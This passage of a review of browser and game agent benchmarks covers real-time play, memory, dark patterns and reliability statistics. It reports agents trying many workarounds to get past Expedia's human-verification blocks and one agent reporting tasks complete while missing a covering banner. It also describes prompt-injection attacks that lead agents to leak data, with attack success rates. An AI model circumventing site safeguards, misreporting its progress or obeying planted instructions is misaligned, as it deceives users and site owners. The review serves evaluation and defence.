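| Simulations | 10.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Arcade games | 5.7% | 45.7% | 65.7% |
| All 170 tasks | 21.2% | 55.3% | 77.1% |

Only one person played at each level, so the human figures could be several points higher or lower with other players. But the difference between the best agent and the novice is 34 points, and the worst agent completed only 12.4% of the tasks. Delay cannot have caused these failures, because the game waited for the agent to act.

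A task counts as a success if the agent reaches the target score, while progress is the share of the way from the starting score to the target that the agent covered at its best. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 21.2% of tasks and averaged 41.9% progress. Each success counts as 100% progress, so successes contribute 21.2 points to that average. The other 20.7 points come from the 78.8% of tasks it failed, on which it got only about 26% of the way to the target on average. By the same calculation, the novice got about 20% of the way on failed tasks, so the agent's failures were no worse than the novice's, but it failed far more often.

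A few failures were near misses. In a Minecraft clone, one agent had mined 90% of the required amount of a resource when it ran out of actions. It had understood the task but worked too slowly. The value of such partial progress depends on the task. A flight booking that is 90% complete is worth nothing, but a customer who orders ten items might accept nine.

### Five levels of ability

Ouyang and colleagues also sorted the games by the main ability each one demands.

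| Level | Main ability | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic control and timing | 3 | Breakout, Stack |
| 2 | Fast reactions | 12 | Flappy Bird, Temple Run 2 |
| 3 | Finding a way through a space | 11 | Pac-Man, Snake |
| 4 | Rules and strategy | 5 | Minesweeper, Wordle |
| 5 | Managing an open world | 3 | Minecraft copy, Monkey Mart |

Agents made the most progress at levels 4 and 2, and much less at levels 1 and 5. Their progress at level 4 fits Atlas's speed at Sudoku. Their progress at level 2 depends on the pause, which lets them work from a series of still pictures instead of relying on reflexes.

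The weakness at level 1 is more surprising, since these games need the least planning. In Stack, the player must drop a moving block onto a tower at exactly the right moment. The scores may be low because the agent can choose an action only after the previous one ends. If the right moment falls in the middle of a half-second wait, the agent misses it even with unlimited time to think. Levels 1 and 5 contain only three games each, so a single awkward game could greatly affect either average.

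### GameWorld with the clock running

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the unpaused version, GameWorld-RT, with two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL.

| Model and controls | Success, paused | Success, running | Seconds per action, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, raw controls | 14.1% | 17.1% | 6.2 |
| Larger, named moves | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.4 |
| Smaller, raw controls | 12.9% | 15.6% | 2.4 |
| Smaller, named moves | 12.4% | 15.6% | 3.4 |

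Every score is higher with the clock running because the limit applies to actions, not time. In the paused version, 100 actions of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds add up to 20 to 50 seconds of play. In the running version, 100 actions at 6.2 seconds each last more than ten minutes, so the agent has far longer to collect points and recover after losing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two sets of scores. A fair comparison needs the same limit on game time in both versions.

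### The same games in late 2026

Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026. They gave each agent up to 100 model calls and 2,000 seconds of game time per task, whether or not the game paused. They first used the harness from *VISTA*, which stores every frame and lets the model zoom in on any of them, but allows only one action per call. With this harness, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 84.1% of the GameWorld tasks when the game paused and 42.9% when it did not.

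The paused score is four times the best result from April and above the expert's 77.1%, although the limits on play were not identical. The best agents have therefore overcome most of the failures that Ouyang and colleagues found with the game paused. Delay is now the main obstacle, since it alone halves the score.

These games are public and many are famous, and the *VISTA* study acknowledges that they may have been in its models' training data. Agents may do worse on less familiar games. In a much broader test, *PlaySuite* (2026) ran 14 open models on 5,630 games from itch.io, a site where independent developers publish their work, and found meaningful progress on only a minority of the games. But open models are generally weaker than GPT-6.1 Sol, so familiarity may account for only part of the difference.

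Zhao and colleagues also built AFK-Bench (short for "away from keyboard"), a set of 120 browser games. They left each game alone for 60 seconds and sorted the games into three equal groups by what happened. In the first, an idle player loses health, a life or the game. In the second, the game keeps moving but the player loses only time. In the third, nothing changes until the player acts.

| Effect of doing nothing | Paused, one action per call | Running, one action per call | Running, with programs |
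|---|---|---|---|
| The player is harmed | 56.7% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| The player loses time | 55.8% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Nothing changes | 55.8% | 60.8% | 83.3% |

The first two columns of scores show that the effect of delay depends on the game. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 40 points where inaction was dangerous, 18 where it only wasted time, and none where the game waited for input.

The last column comes from AutoPILOT, a harness that lets the model write a short program to play for it. In the shooting game Praxis Fighter X, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that finds the ship by its blue pixels, looks for brightly coloured bullets nearby, and moves away from them while firing. Each step takes about 0.4 seconds because no model is involved, so a slow model delays only the program's start. Control returns to the model when the program finishes or requests help, or when the screen changes greatly.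 The agent lost three times before a program took over and won, 86 seconds into the session.

The agent with programs did better even when the games paused (73.1% overall, compared with 56.1% for the agent limited to single actions), because one call could produce many actions. In real time, it sent an average of 681 actions per game from 43 calls. With three times as many calls, the single-action agent raised its real-time score from 37.5% to 55.0%, so the limit on calls caused part of its weakness.

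The programs also depend heavily on restarts. In the games where inaction is dangerous, the agent with programs won 11.7% of the time without a restart, compared with 8.3% for the agent without them. With up to 20 restarts, the agent with programs won 54.2% of the time and the other agent won 15.8%.

Qiu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Their model wrote a program to play the game, then used a recording of its play to revise it before the next attempt. On GameWorld in real time, the programs averaged 47.8% progress, while a small model trained to play directly averaged 30.9%. The comparison favours the programs because their figure is the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, whereas the small model had one three-minute attempt.

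### Misreading, mistiming and breaking the rules

Even a simple failure can have several causes, each needing a different fix. Qiu and colleagues give the example of Snake, where the player steers a growing snake around a board. If it hits a wall, the agent may have misjudged where the snake's head was, followed a bad rule for turning, or chosen the right turn but made it too late. Ouyang and colleagues sort failures into four types: perception, fine control, instruction-following and memory.

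**Perception.** An agent that misreads the screen can fail even when its decisions are sensible. In Stein.world, Atlas picked up a pair of trousers and described it as a stool. Such mistakes can happen because the model sees the image at low resolution, in which case a better harness can help. The *VISTA* study gave GPT-5.6 Sol 39 visual puzzles with mazes or tangled lines. The model solved 41.0% in the standard setup and 63.2% when it could enlarge parts of the image and read the colours of individual pixels. Following a drawn line was also the hardest task for the best models in Artificial Analysis's office test.

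Perception errors matter on almost any website, because misreading a date or price can easily lead to a mistake that nobody notices. The risk is greatest where the information exists only as an image, such as a chart, a seating plan or a scanned document.

In failures of fine control, the agent has the right strategy but acts at slightly the wrong moment or in slightly the wrong place. Ouyang and colleagues show a series of Flappy Bird frames that look almost identical, but the right action alternates between tapping and waiting.

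Five models played GameWorld with both raw mouse and keyboard controls and named moves, which helps separate timing problems from trouble using the controls. If finding the right key or position had been the main problem, named moves should have raised the models' scores. But success rates differed by at most 1.2 points, and two models did slightly better with raw controls. Named moves do not help with timing, because the agent still has to choose the right frame in which to jump.

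On ordinary websites, exact placement matters for sliders, maps, drawing tools and anything else drawn on a canvas. Most other controls are large enough to hit or have a label the harness can use. Exact timing matters much less, since a button is normally still there a second later.

Agents sometimes fail to follow instructions about which actions are allowed. One tried to click in a game that allowed only the keyboard. Another tried to "craft a workbench", which takes several moves, when the rules allowed one move at a time. Such errors were rare in GameWorld, where only 0.8% of all proposed actions were invalid and most models proposed almost none. GLM-4.6V had the highest rate, 8.3%, mainly because it described actions without issuing commands.

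An agent that rarely attempts invalid actions can still break the conditions in a request, such as a maximum price, because buying an item that is too expensive takes only valid clicks. Failure to follow the task's instructions is the error to worry about on real websites, and it accounted for 18 of 122 genuine failures in the audit by Dong and colleagues.

**Memory.** An agent may forget what it has already seen or tried, and so repeat an action that has no effect. Games lasting a minute or two are a weak test of this because the agent has little to remember.

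### Long games and forgotten clues

Ouyang and colleagues tested memory by giving the larger Qwen model a record of zero, one or two previous rounds, including the screenshots. Average progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named moves but fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with raw controls. The researchers suggest that a record of named moves is easier to use than a list of clicks and key presses, but the changes are small enough that ordinary variation between runs could account for much of them. Memory had a clearer effect on speed, as two rounds of it increased the time per action with raw controls from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds, which would be a serious handicap in a game that does not pause.

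Two rounds are also too few to test whether an agent can use something it saw much earlier. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tests this with 34 detective stories, escape rooms and similar games that the agent must finish from beginning to end. None has a strict time limit or calls for fast reactions, so delay can't explain an agent's failures. In the human recordings, players used a clue an average of 251 steps after finding it.

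Thirteen people completed 97.1% of the games, averaging 26 minutes and 1,142 steps per game. The agents had a limit of 1,000 steps. With that limit, people completed 51.0%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the agents' results. The best agents finished only two of the 34 games (5.9%), both hidden-object games.

The agents kept returning to the same places and repeating the same actions. In escape rooms, they tended to stay near the door because escaping was the goal, and missed clues elsewhere. Some of these failures came from memory and some from planning, and an experiment with hints helps to separate the two. When testers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a list of the steps for solving a Sherlock Holmes mystery, it completed every stage in 758 turns. Without the list, it completed one stage in 1,000 turns. The model could evidently operate the game but not work out what to do next. In a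 game set in a computer office, it failed at the first stage even with hints, because that stage depended on recognizing a complicated pattern.

Knowing about a game did not guarantee success either. GPT-4o's answers to some questions suggested that it had seen parts of these games in training. In one case, it identified the right action but failed to carry it out when playing.

The same study tested a three-step method meant to improve the agents' memory. The agent explores and writes down clues, matches the clues to things it has seen, and then tries the most promising combinations, repeating these steps as it plays. On a sample of five games, agents completed 42.4% of the stages with exploration alone and 65.6% with all three steps. Across all 34 games, the method improved a model's results by at most 2.8 percentage points. Writing clues down helped, but agents still had trouble working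 out how to use them.

The models in *FlashAdventure* are old, and newer results suggest that agents have improved a lot. The *VISTA* study added features one at a time to GPT-5.6 Sol's harness for ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games with unexplained rules. The model scored 70.1% with a continuous conversation and a place to keep notes, and 94.1% when it could also look back at any earlier frame in full detail. When the board reset in one game, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. Many apparent memory failures may therefore come from harnesses that discard old screenshots. Looking back is less useful under time pressure. On AFK-Bench in real time, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 38.3% with *VISTA*'s memory and 38.9% with a plain harness.

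Memory is probably the most important of these weaknesses for office work and long errands. To find the cheapest of twelve hotels with free cancellation, for example, an agent has to remember the third hotel when it reaches the twelfth. An agent that forgets something in an adventure game can't continue, but on a website it usually gets no warning that it has forgotten anything.

### When delay matters on a website

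Ordinary websites require almost nothing like steering a paddle or dodging bullets. A form waits for the next entry as a board game waits for the next move, and delay did not hurt GPT-6.1 Sol's performance in games of that kind. An agent that scores zero in Flappy Bird may therefore still be good at filling in a tax form.

Some web tasks depend on speed, such as buying tickets for a popular concert, bidding in an auction or booking the last seat in a cinema. Realtime-Bench contains 30 such tasks on imitation websites, along with 20 games. In one task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. With the clock running, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort completed 52.2% of the web tasks, and people completed 7.3%. In the games, people completed 72.0% and the best agent completed 31.7%.

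Tang and colleagues suggest that people scored low on the web tasks because they needed time to understand detailed and unfamiliar rules, which an agent reads almost instantly. Someone buying a ticket from a familiar site would not have this problem. The result still shows that an agent that clicks slowly can beat a person who clicks faster when the task involves a lot of reading. Even so, the best agent failed nearly half of the web tasks.

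More reasoning can lower an agent's success rate under time pressure. Across all 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% at low effort to 58% at high effort with the clock stopped, but fell from 16% to 8% with the clock running. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds checking its first move and lost its turn. The effect differed between models, so a buyer with an urgent task should test more than one effort setting instead of choosing the highest.

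Tang and colleagues used a model to find the main cause of each of 2,326 failed runs. Timing accounted for 41.0%:

- thinking for too long (19.0%)
- acting when it was better to wait, or waiting when it was better to act (13.0%)
- missing a change on the page (9.0%)

Another 15.8% came from errors in operating the interface. These shares are approximate, because a run can go wrong in more than one way and the model had to assign each run a single cause.

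Failing to notice a change on the page is the timing error most likely to cause trouble outside auctions and ticket sales. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop sales for two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an order update then reopened one with 14 places available. The model received a screenshot that showed this, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving a cancelled cruise on sale. A faster model could have made the same mistake, because the information was already on the screen. Prices, stock and appointments also change while an agent works on ordinary sites, so it needs to check the page again before it reports a task as done.

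Programs like those in AutoPILOT could help with some urgent web tasks, for example by watching a page and clicking as soon as a seat becomes free. But in the games where delay was most dangerous, most of their wins came after earlier losses, and someone trying to buy a concert ticket may get only one attempt.

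## Refusals and pages that try to mislead

Agents sometimes fail a task because they refuse to do it. One WebGames challenge asks the agent to tick a box declaring that it is human. In the first trial, Claude declined, while the other models ticked the box. The grader checks only for the password, so it scored Claude's refusal the same as a failure to find the box.

### Ability and policy in one score

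A score like this reflects both what an agent can do and what its developer has trained it to be willing to do. If two agents are equally skilled but only one will claim to be human, the other scores two percentage points lower on the 51 challenges. Claude's refusal did not change its rank, since one more success would have raised its score from 35.3% to 37.3% and left it in third place. But the effect grows with the number of such requests, and it gives developers who want a high score a reason to make their models less cautious.

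When an agent refuses to tick a box confirming that it is human, it fails the user, who is human, may regard the box as a formality, and still has to do the task. But the refusal is correct conduct toward the site, which requires a human visitor, because the agent would be making a false statement to get in. WebGames is an unusual case because the testers own the page and want the agent to tick the box, so nobody is deceived. However, an agent that ticks it there will probably do the same on a real site.

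A single pass rate can't serve both the user and the site, so testers should report how many challenges an agent solved, failed and declined. If the box was Claude's only refusal, it solved 18, failed 32 and declined 1. These counts give a solve rate of 35.3% on all challenges and 36.0% on those attempted. The second rate is a poor headline figure on its own, because an agent can raise it by declining whatever looks difficult. An agent that solved 18 of the 51 challenges and declined 20 would score 58% on those it attempted. Testers should therefore also list which challenges each agent declined.

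Testers also need a rule for recognizing a refusal. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) told some of their agents that they could stop if they felt stuck or didn't want to continue. People often abandon a manipulative page, and the researchers treat this as a valid way to avoid the manipulation. But because the instruction lets an agent stop for either reason, a tester has to read the agent's stated reason to know whether to count the run as a failure or a refusal.

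### Three trouble spots on the live web

Human-verification tests are a regular obstacle on real websites. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to submit their own tasks, such as finding the last train of the day from Cardiff to Barry Docks. Two randomly chosen models attempted each task with the Browser Use harness. The person who submitted the task then voted for the better run, marked each step as correct or incorrect, and explained what had gone wrong.

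The study kept 109 tasks and compared five models. DeepSeek-R1 came first in the users' votes, although it was the only model that could not see screenshots. The ranking is imprecise because each of the ten possible pairs of models had only about 11 comparisons. The comments on individual steps are more useful. Anupam and colleagues grouped them by topic, chose three recurring problems and built a larger test for each.

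The researchers wrote 220 tasks for the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked their agents with human-verification tests. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of workarounds, including some that no other model used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most likely to switch to a different website, doing so in 60% of tasks, compared with 5% for o4-mini. Claude also made further attempts to reach Expedia in most tasks, so it was not simply respecting the block.

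Anupam and colleagues take the range of things o4-mini tried as a sign that it is better at getting around these tests. A site owner would see the same behaviour as a fault. The study recorded what the models tried but not how often they got in, so it is better evidence of persistence than of success. Switching sites is also hard to classify. The request named Expedia. A hotel price from another site may still be useful, but the agent has to tell the user where it came from.

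**Pop-up banners.** The second test had 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page.

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Reported the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

DeepSeek-R1 never detected the banner and reported success most often. Anupam and colleagues conclude that the model misleads users, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1 reads the page as a list of elements, which a banner may not hide, so some of its 43 answers could be correct. The judge, o4-mini, recorded only whether each agent reported that it had finished, and it also judged its own runs.

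An agent sometimes opens a site it expects to be useful instead of searching first, and then gets lost there. In a follow-up test with 100 trivia questions, this behaviour almost disappeared. Across 500 attempts, agents went directly to Wikipedia once and answered from memory nine times, all with o4-mini. Most of the other attempts began with a Google search, although Gemini failed on half of its questions. Trivia gives an agent little reason to visit a particular site, so the follow-up is weak evidence of how agents would handle a request to find a train on a named booking site.

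### Adversarial resistance in WebGames

Unlike human-verification tests, which are openly meant to keep agents out, some pages let agents in and are designed to change what they do. The adversarial resistance domain in the 150-challenge version of WebGames by Thomas and colleagues tests agents on such pages. A simple example from the original set is Prompt Defender, in which the agent must find the real password on a deceptive page.

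A pass-or-fail score is too coarse for a challenge that tries to mislead the agent, because it counts an agent misled into reporting a decoy the same as one that runs out of steps, and only the first result is a warning about security. The best system's 48% covers all five domains combined, so it doesn't show how well that system resists deception. A fixed page also tests resistance only to the tricks its designers chose.

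### Deceptive page design

Commercial websites often use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they did not intend. For example, a shop may add a warranty to the basket or make "accept all cookies" much easier to find than "reject". An agent that falls for one may still complete the task, so an ordinary success rate can hide the problem.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites on which they could switch dark patterns on and off. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of task and pattern, three times each. On average, an agent fell for a single pattern in 41% of runs. The study separates runs by whether the agent finished the task and whether the pattern deceived it. (WebArena and VisualWebArena here are the agents published with those benchmarks.)

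| Agent | Finished, not deceived | Finished, deceived | Unfinished, deceived | Unfinished, not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 21.6% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 66.3% |
| WebArena | 17.9% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| DoBrowser | 16.3% | 29.5% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Skyvern | 15.9% | 40.5% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Browser Use | 13.6% | 46.2% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 12.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% | 55.7% |

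Browser Use succeeds about twice as often as Agent-E, at about 60% against 30%, but Agent-E completes more tasks without being deceived. Agent-E's low deception rate is less impressive than it looks, because it failed two-thirds of the tasks without being deceived, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the trap. The first column avoids the problems with both rates by counting only runs where the agent completed the task and was not deceived. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a paper on defending agents, uses the same measure as its main result and calls it Safe Task Completion.

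*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested how dark patterns affect agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from saved copies of real websites. Each generated task also had a version without the dark pattern, which agents solved at least 98.7% of the time. The pattern steered agents in 60% to 79% of runs, compared with 31% for people, and cut the agents' success rates to between 20% and 37%. The gap between people and agents was much smaller when the pattern added costs or items without asking, which misled people 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than it misled the best agent.

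Defences only partly protected agents from dark patterns. A warning that described the patterns reduced their effectiveness by 12% on average, and a second model that pointed out suspicious elements reduced it by 28.6%. Some agents recognized the trick and still made the wrong choice, for instance by misreading a double negative in a question about sharing personal data.

### Shops that tell the truth but steer the agent

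A shop can also steer an agent without false information or hidden traps. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine online marketplaces and wrote 52 requests, each with a single best product. Every request had two versions with the same products and prices. In one, the shop used eight common sales practices, including sponsored listings, low-stock messages and charges that appear late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without these practices and 17.3% with them.

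GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Sponsored placement caused much of the drop. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. The agent then looked at the product in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. Because the agent had looked at the product in most runs even before the move, the new position must have changed how the agent judged it.

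The errors are easy to miss because the purchases look reasonable. In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of runs without steering and in none of the 50 runs with steering. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's fixed requirements, so a grader that checked only those requirements would have passed every purchase.

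Li and colleagues also found that the wording of a request can change what the agent buys. For example, they asked for the lightest laptop with the longest battery life, without saying which mattered more, and then reversed the order of the two features. The agent usually favoured whichever came first, in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Users who care more about one feature should therefore say so, and those who care equally about both can't assume that the agent will treat them equally.

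A better harness recovered most of the loss in the large shop. It had the agent write down the request in a fixed form before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 0% to 80%, while giving the same advice in the prompt raised it only to 13.3%. But the harness made a smaller GPT-5.6 model take 2.6 times as long, and it barely helped a much smaller open model.

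### Do stronger models resist better?

The two studies appear to disagree. Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns steered the smallest version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL in 38.5% of runs and the largest in 73.7%. More reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable. With a short reasoning limit, it dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With a longer one, it closed the pop-up but later took the message as a sign that the product was good, and bought it.

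Li and colleagues found the opposite in their standard general shop, where more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases from 51.7% to 90.0%. The results disagree partly because the measures differ. A weak agent that gets stuck counts as undeceived in DECEPTICON but earns nothing in CAVEAT. The models' ages also matter. At low effort with steering, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. Resistance seems to have improved recently, but the result from the 88-page shop is a strong reason not to assume a capable model is safe on any large marketplace.

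### Hidden instructions in web pages

Unlike dark patterns, which are aimed at people, prompt injection is aimed at the model. An attacker places instructions in a page, often where a person would not see them, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's request. An agent logged in to someone's accounts could then leak private data or take actions the user never asked for.

Published attack success rates have fallen quickly. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without added safeguards and 1.4% of the time with them. In July 2026, the company reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the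 time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Attacks could still succeed even though none did in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing what fails, so assuming a random sample probably understates the risk.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they are repeated. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on a system operated through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.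 In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a success rate from one setting is weak evidence about another.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a vendor's summary, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 1.000 for injections through connectors, which link the model to other services, and 0.910 for cases involving search and function calls. Neither figure measures attacks on an agent browsing ordinary pages.

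Benchmarks that report an attack success rate also need to report a completion rate, because an agent that refused every task would have a perfect security score. The most useful result for someone choosing an agent is the share of tasks it completes correctly while hostile instructions are on the page, along with separate counts of the runs it declined and the runs in which it obeyed the attacker.

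## What repeated runs show

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Many benchmark scores are based on a single run of each task, so they cannot show how often this happens. To measure it, testers have to repeat the tasks and choose how to count the results.

### Two ways to count

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With one attempt, both equal the success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

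To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of k-run groups that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of one task and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups. Of these, 35 contain three successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. Only one group contains three failures, so a developer could just as honestly report a pass@3 of 119/120, or 0.99, from the same ten runs.

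Cubing the observed success rate is simpler and gives 0.34 here, but unlike the formula above, it overestimates the chance of three successes on average. The error is largest with few runs. If an agent solves a task half the time and the tester runs it once, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, and cubing changes neither. The average estimate is then 0.5, although the true chance of three successes is 0.125.

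The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Both agents compared earlier succeed in 80% of attempts, but the steady one always solves the same tasks, while the erratic one can fail on any task.

| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic agent | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

The erratic agent looks almost perfect on pass@5. That metric is fair if someone can check five attempts and keep the best one, but misleading if each attempt places an order.

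### When one success is enough

Pass@k makes sense for testing a new game, because one completed run proves that a level can be finished and a failed run only takes up time. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents could do this work in place of people. Three agents each made 20 separate attempts at each of 118 levels from 20 browser games, with a limit of five minutes per attempt. Three people played the same levels under the same time limit.

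| | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 83% | 67% | 63% | 52% |
| pass@10 | 92% | 75% | 76% | 68% |
| pass@20 | 92% | 82% | 79% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 was 16 points behind human players with five attempts and came within 10 points with 20. The agents began every attempt with no memory of earlier ones, while people learn from their mistakes, so an agent that kept notes might do better. But the researchers left out action games and shooters because slow responses would have confused the results. The agents did worst on platform games, which need well-timed jumps. With ten attempts, GPT-5.4 passed 64% of those levels and people passed 87%.

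The table gives little information about how often an agent succeeds on the first try. GPT-5.4's single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 13% to 67%. It would be 67% if the agent passed the same levels every time, and it can't be below 13% because five attempts can at most multiply the single-attempt rate by five. The continued rise from 67% to 82% shows that the agent passed some levels only occasionally.

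### Ten runs of the same desktop tasks

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that includes web browsing and office software. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It solved the remaining 42% in some runs and not in others.

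The 36% is low for anyone who wants to delegate a daily task, but it is much higher than it would be if the agent were equally likely to solve every task. The same agent had a success rate of 57.6% in the study's other experiments, and with that chance on every task, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them ten times in a row. The agent handles some tasks dependably, but a single run cannot show which ones.

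The other experiments used three runs per task.

| Model | Success rate | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

The last column is pass^3 divided by the success rate, which is the chance that an agent that has just completed a task will complete it again the next two times. For GPT-5 this is about four in five. These models are all several generations old, so the figures are better evidence about what causes unreliability than about how reliable today's best agents are.

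### Comparing the same task before and after a change

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and looked for changes in reliability. They used two paired tests, which compare each task's results across conditions, because overall averages could stay the same even if an agent became reliable on 50 tasks and unreliable on 50 others.

McNemar's test counts a task as reliable only if all three runs succeed. If b tasks become reliable after the change and c tasks stop being reliable, the test calculates

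χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A χ² value above about 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If 40 tasks improve and 20 get worse, the net gain is 20 and χ² is 6.7, which is significant. If 100 improve and 80 get worse, the net gain is still 20, but χ² is only 2.2, because a difference of 20 could easily be chance when so many tasks change in both directions.

McNemar's test does not count a task's improvement from one success in three runs to two, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does. The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. The two tests can therefore give different results. When Kimi received clearer instructions, its net gain of nine reliable tasks was not significant, but its average gain of 0.14 successes per task was.

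The study makes 24 comparisons and applies both tests to each, so a couple of results would probably look significant even if none of the changes had any effect. Chance could therefore explain the borderline results, but not the larger effects.

### Why removing randomness did not help much

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. To reduce variation between runs, developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely word. Small differences can remain, because a server's arithmetic may round differently depending on how many requests it is handling. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used software that prevents these differences, so the same input always gave the same output. In another condition, the model wrote a plan from the request and the first screenshot, and every run had to follow that plan.

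These experiments used three small open models. Each cell gives the success rate, then pass^3.

| Model | Normal | No randomness in the model | No randomness and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Removing randomness made OpenCUA and UI-TARS more reliable and Qwen less so. All three changes were statistically significant, with a net gain or loss of about 20 tasks. The fixed plan undid most of Qwen's loss.

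The gap between the success rate and pass^3 in each cell shows how much results varied between runs. If every task had the same result each time, the two numbers would be equal. Even with the model's randomness removed, gaps of 8 to 13 points remained, so the variation must have come from the computer the agent was using. If a window opens a moment later in one run, the screenshot is slightly different, which can lead the model to take a different action and the rest of the run to change.

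Removing randomness also makes an agent repeat its mistakes. If the most likely action is wrong, the model will choose it every time it sees the same screen. Some randomness gives it a chance to try something else. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that agents need this flexibility to cope with small changes. This fits the audit by Dong and colleagues, in which the most common failure was repeating an action that had no effect. A fixed plan has a similar weakness. The model writes it before trying anything, and a bad plan fails in every run.

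### A different wallpaper

The same study tested how much the appearance of the desktop matters. The researchers made two altered versions with different cursor sizes, icons, time zones and positions for the dock (the bar that holds the application icons). One version also had new wallpaper. These changes should not affect whether an agent can do a task, although the time zone could conceivably matter for tasks that involve dates. The researchers compared three runs on the normal desktop with another three, two of which used the altered versions.

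Claude's success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, and its pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a significant net loss of 20 reliable tasks. The drop in its average success rate was only about half as large as the drop in pass^3. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not significant, and Kimi's hardly changed. Kimi's results already varied so much on the normal desktop that further changes made little difference. Claude was the most reliable of the three models and lost the most, probably because it had the most reliable tasks to lose.

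### Clearer requests and honest feedback

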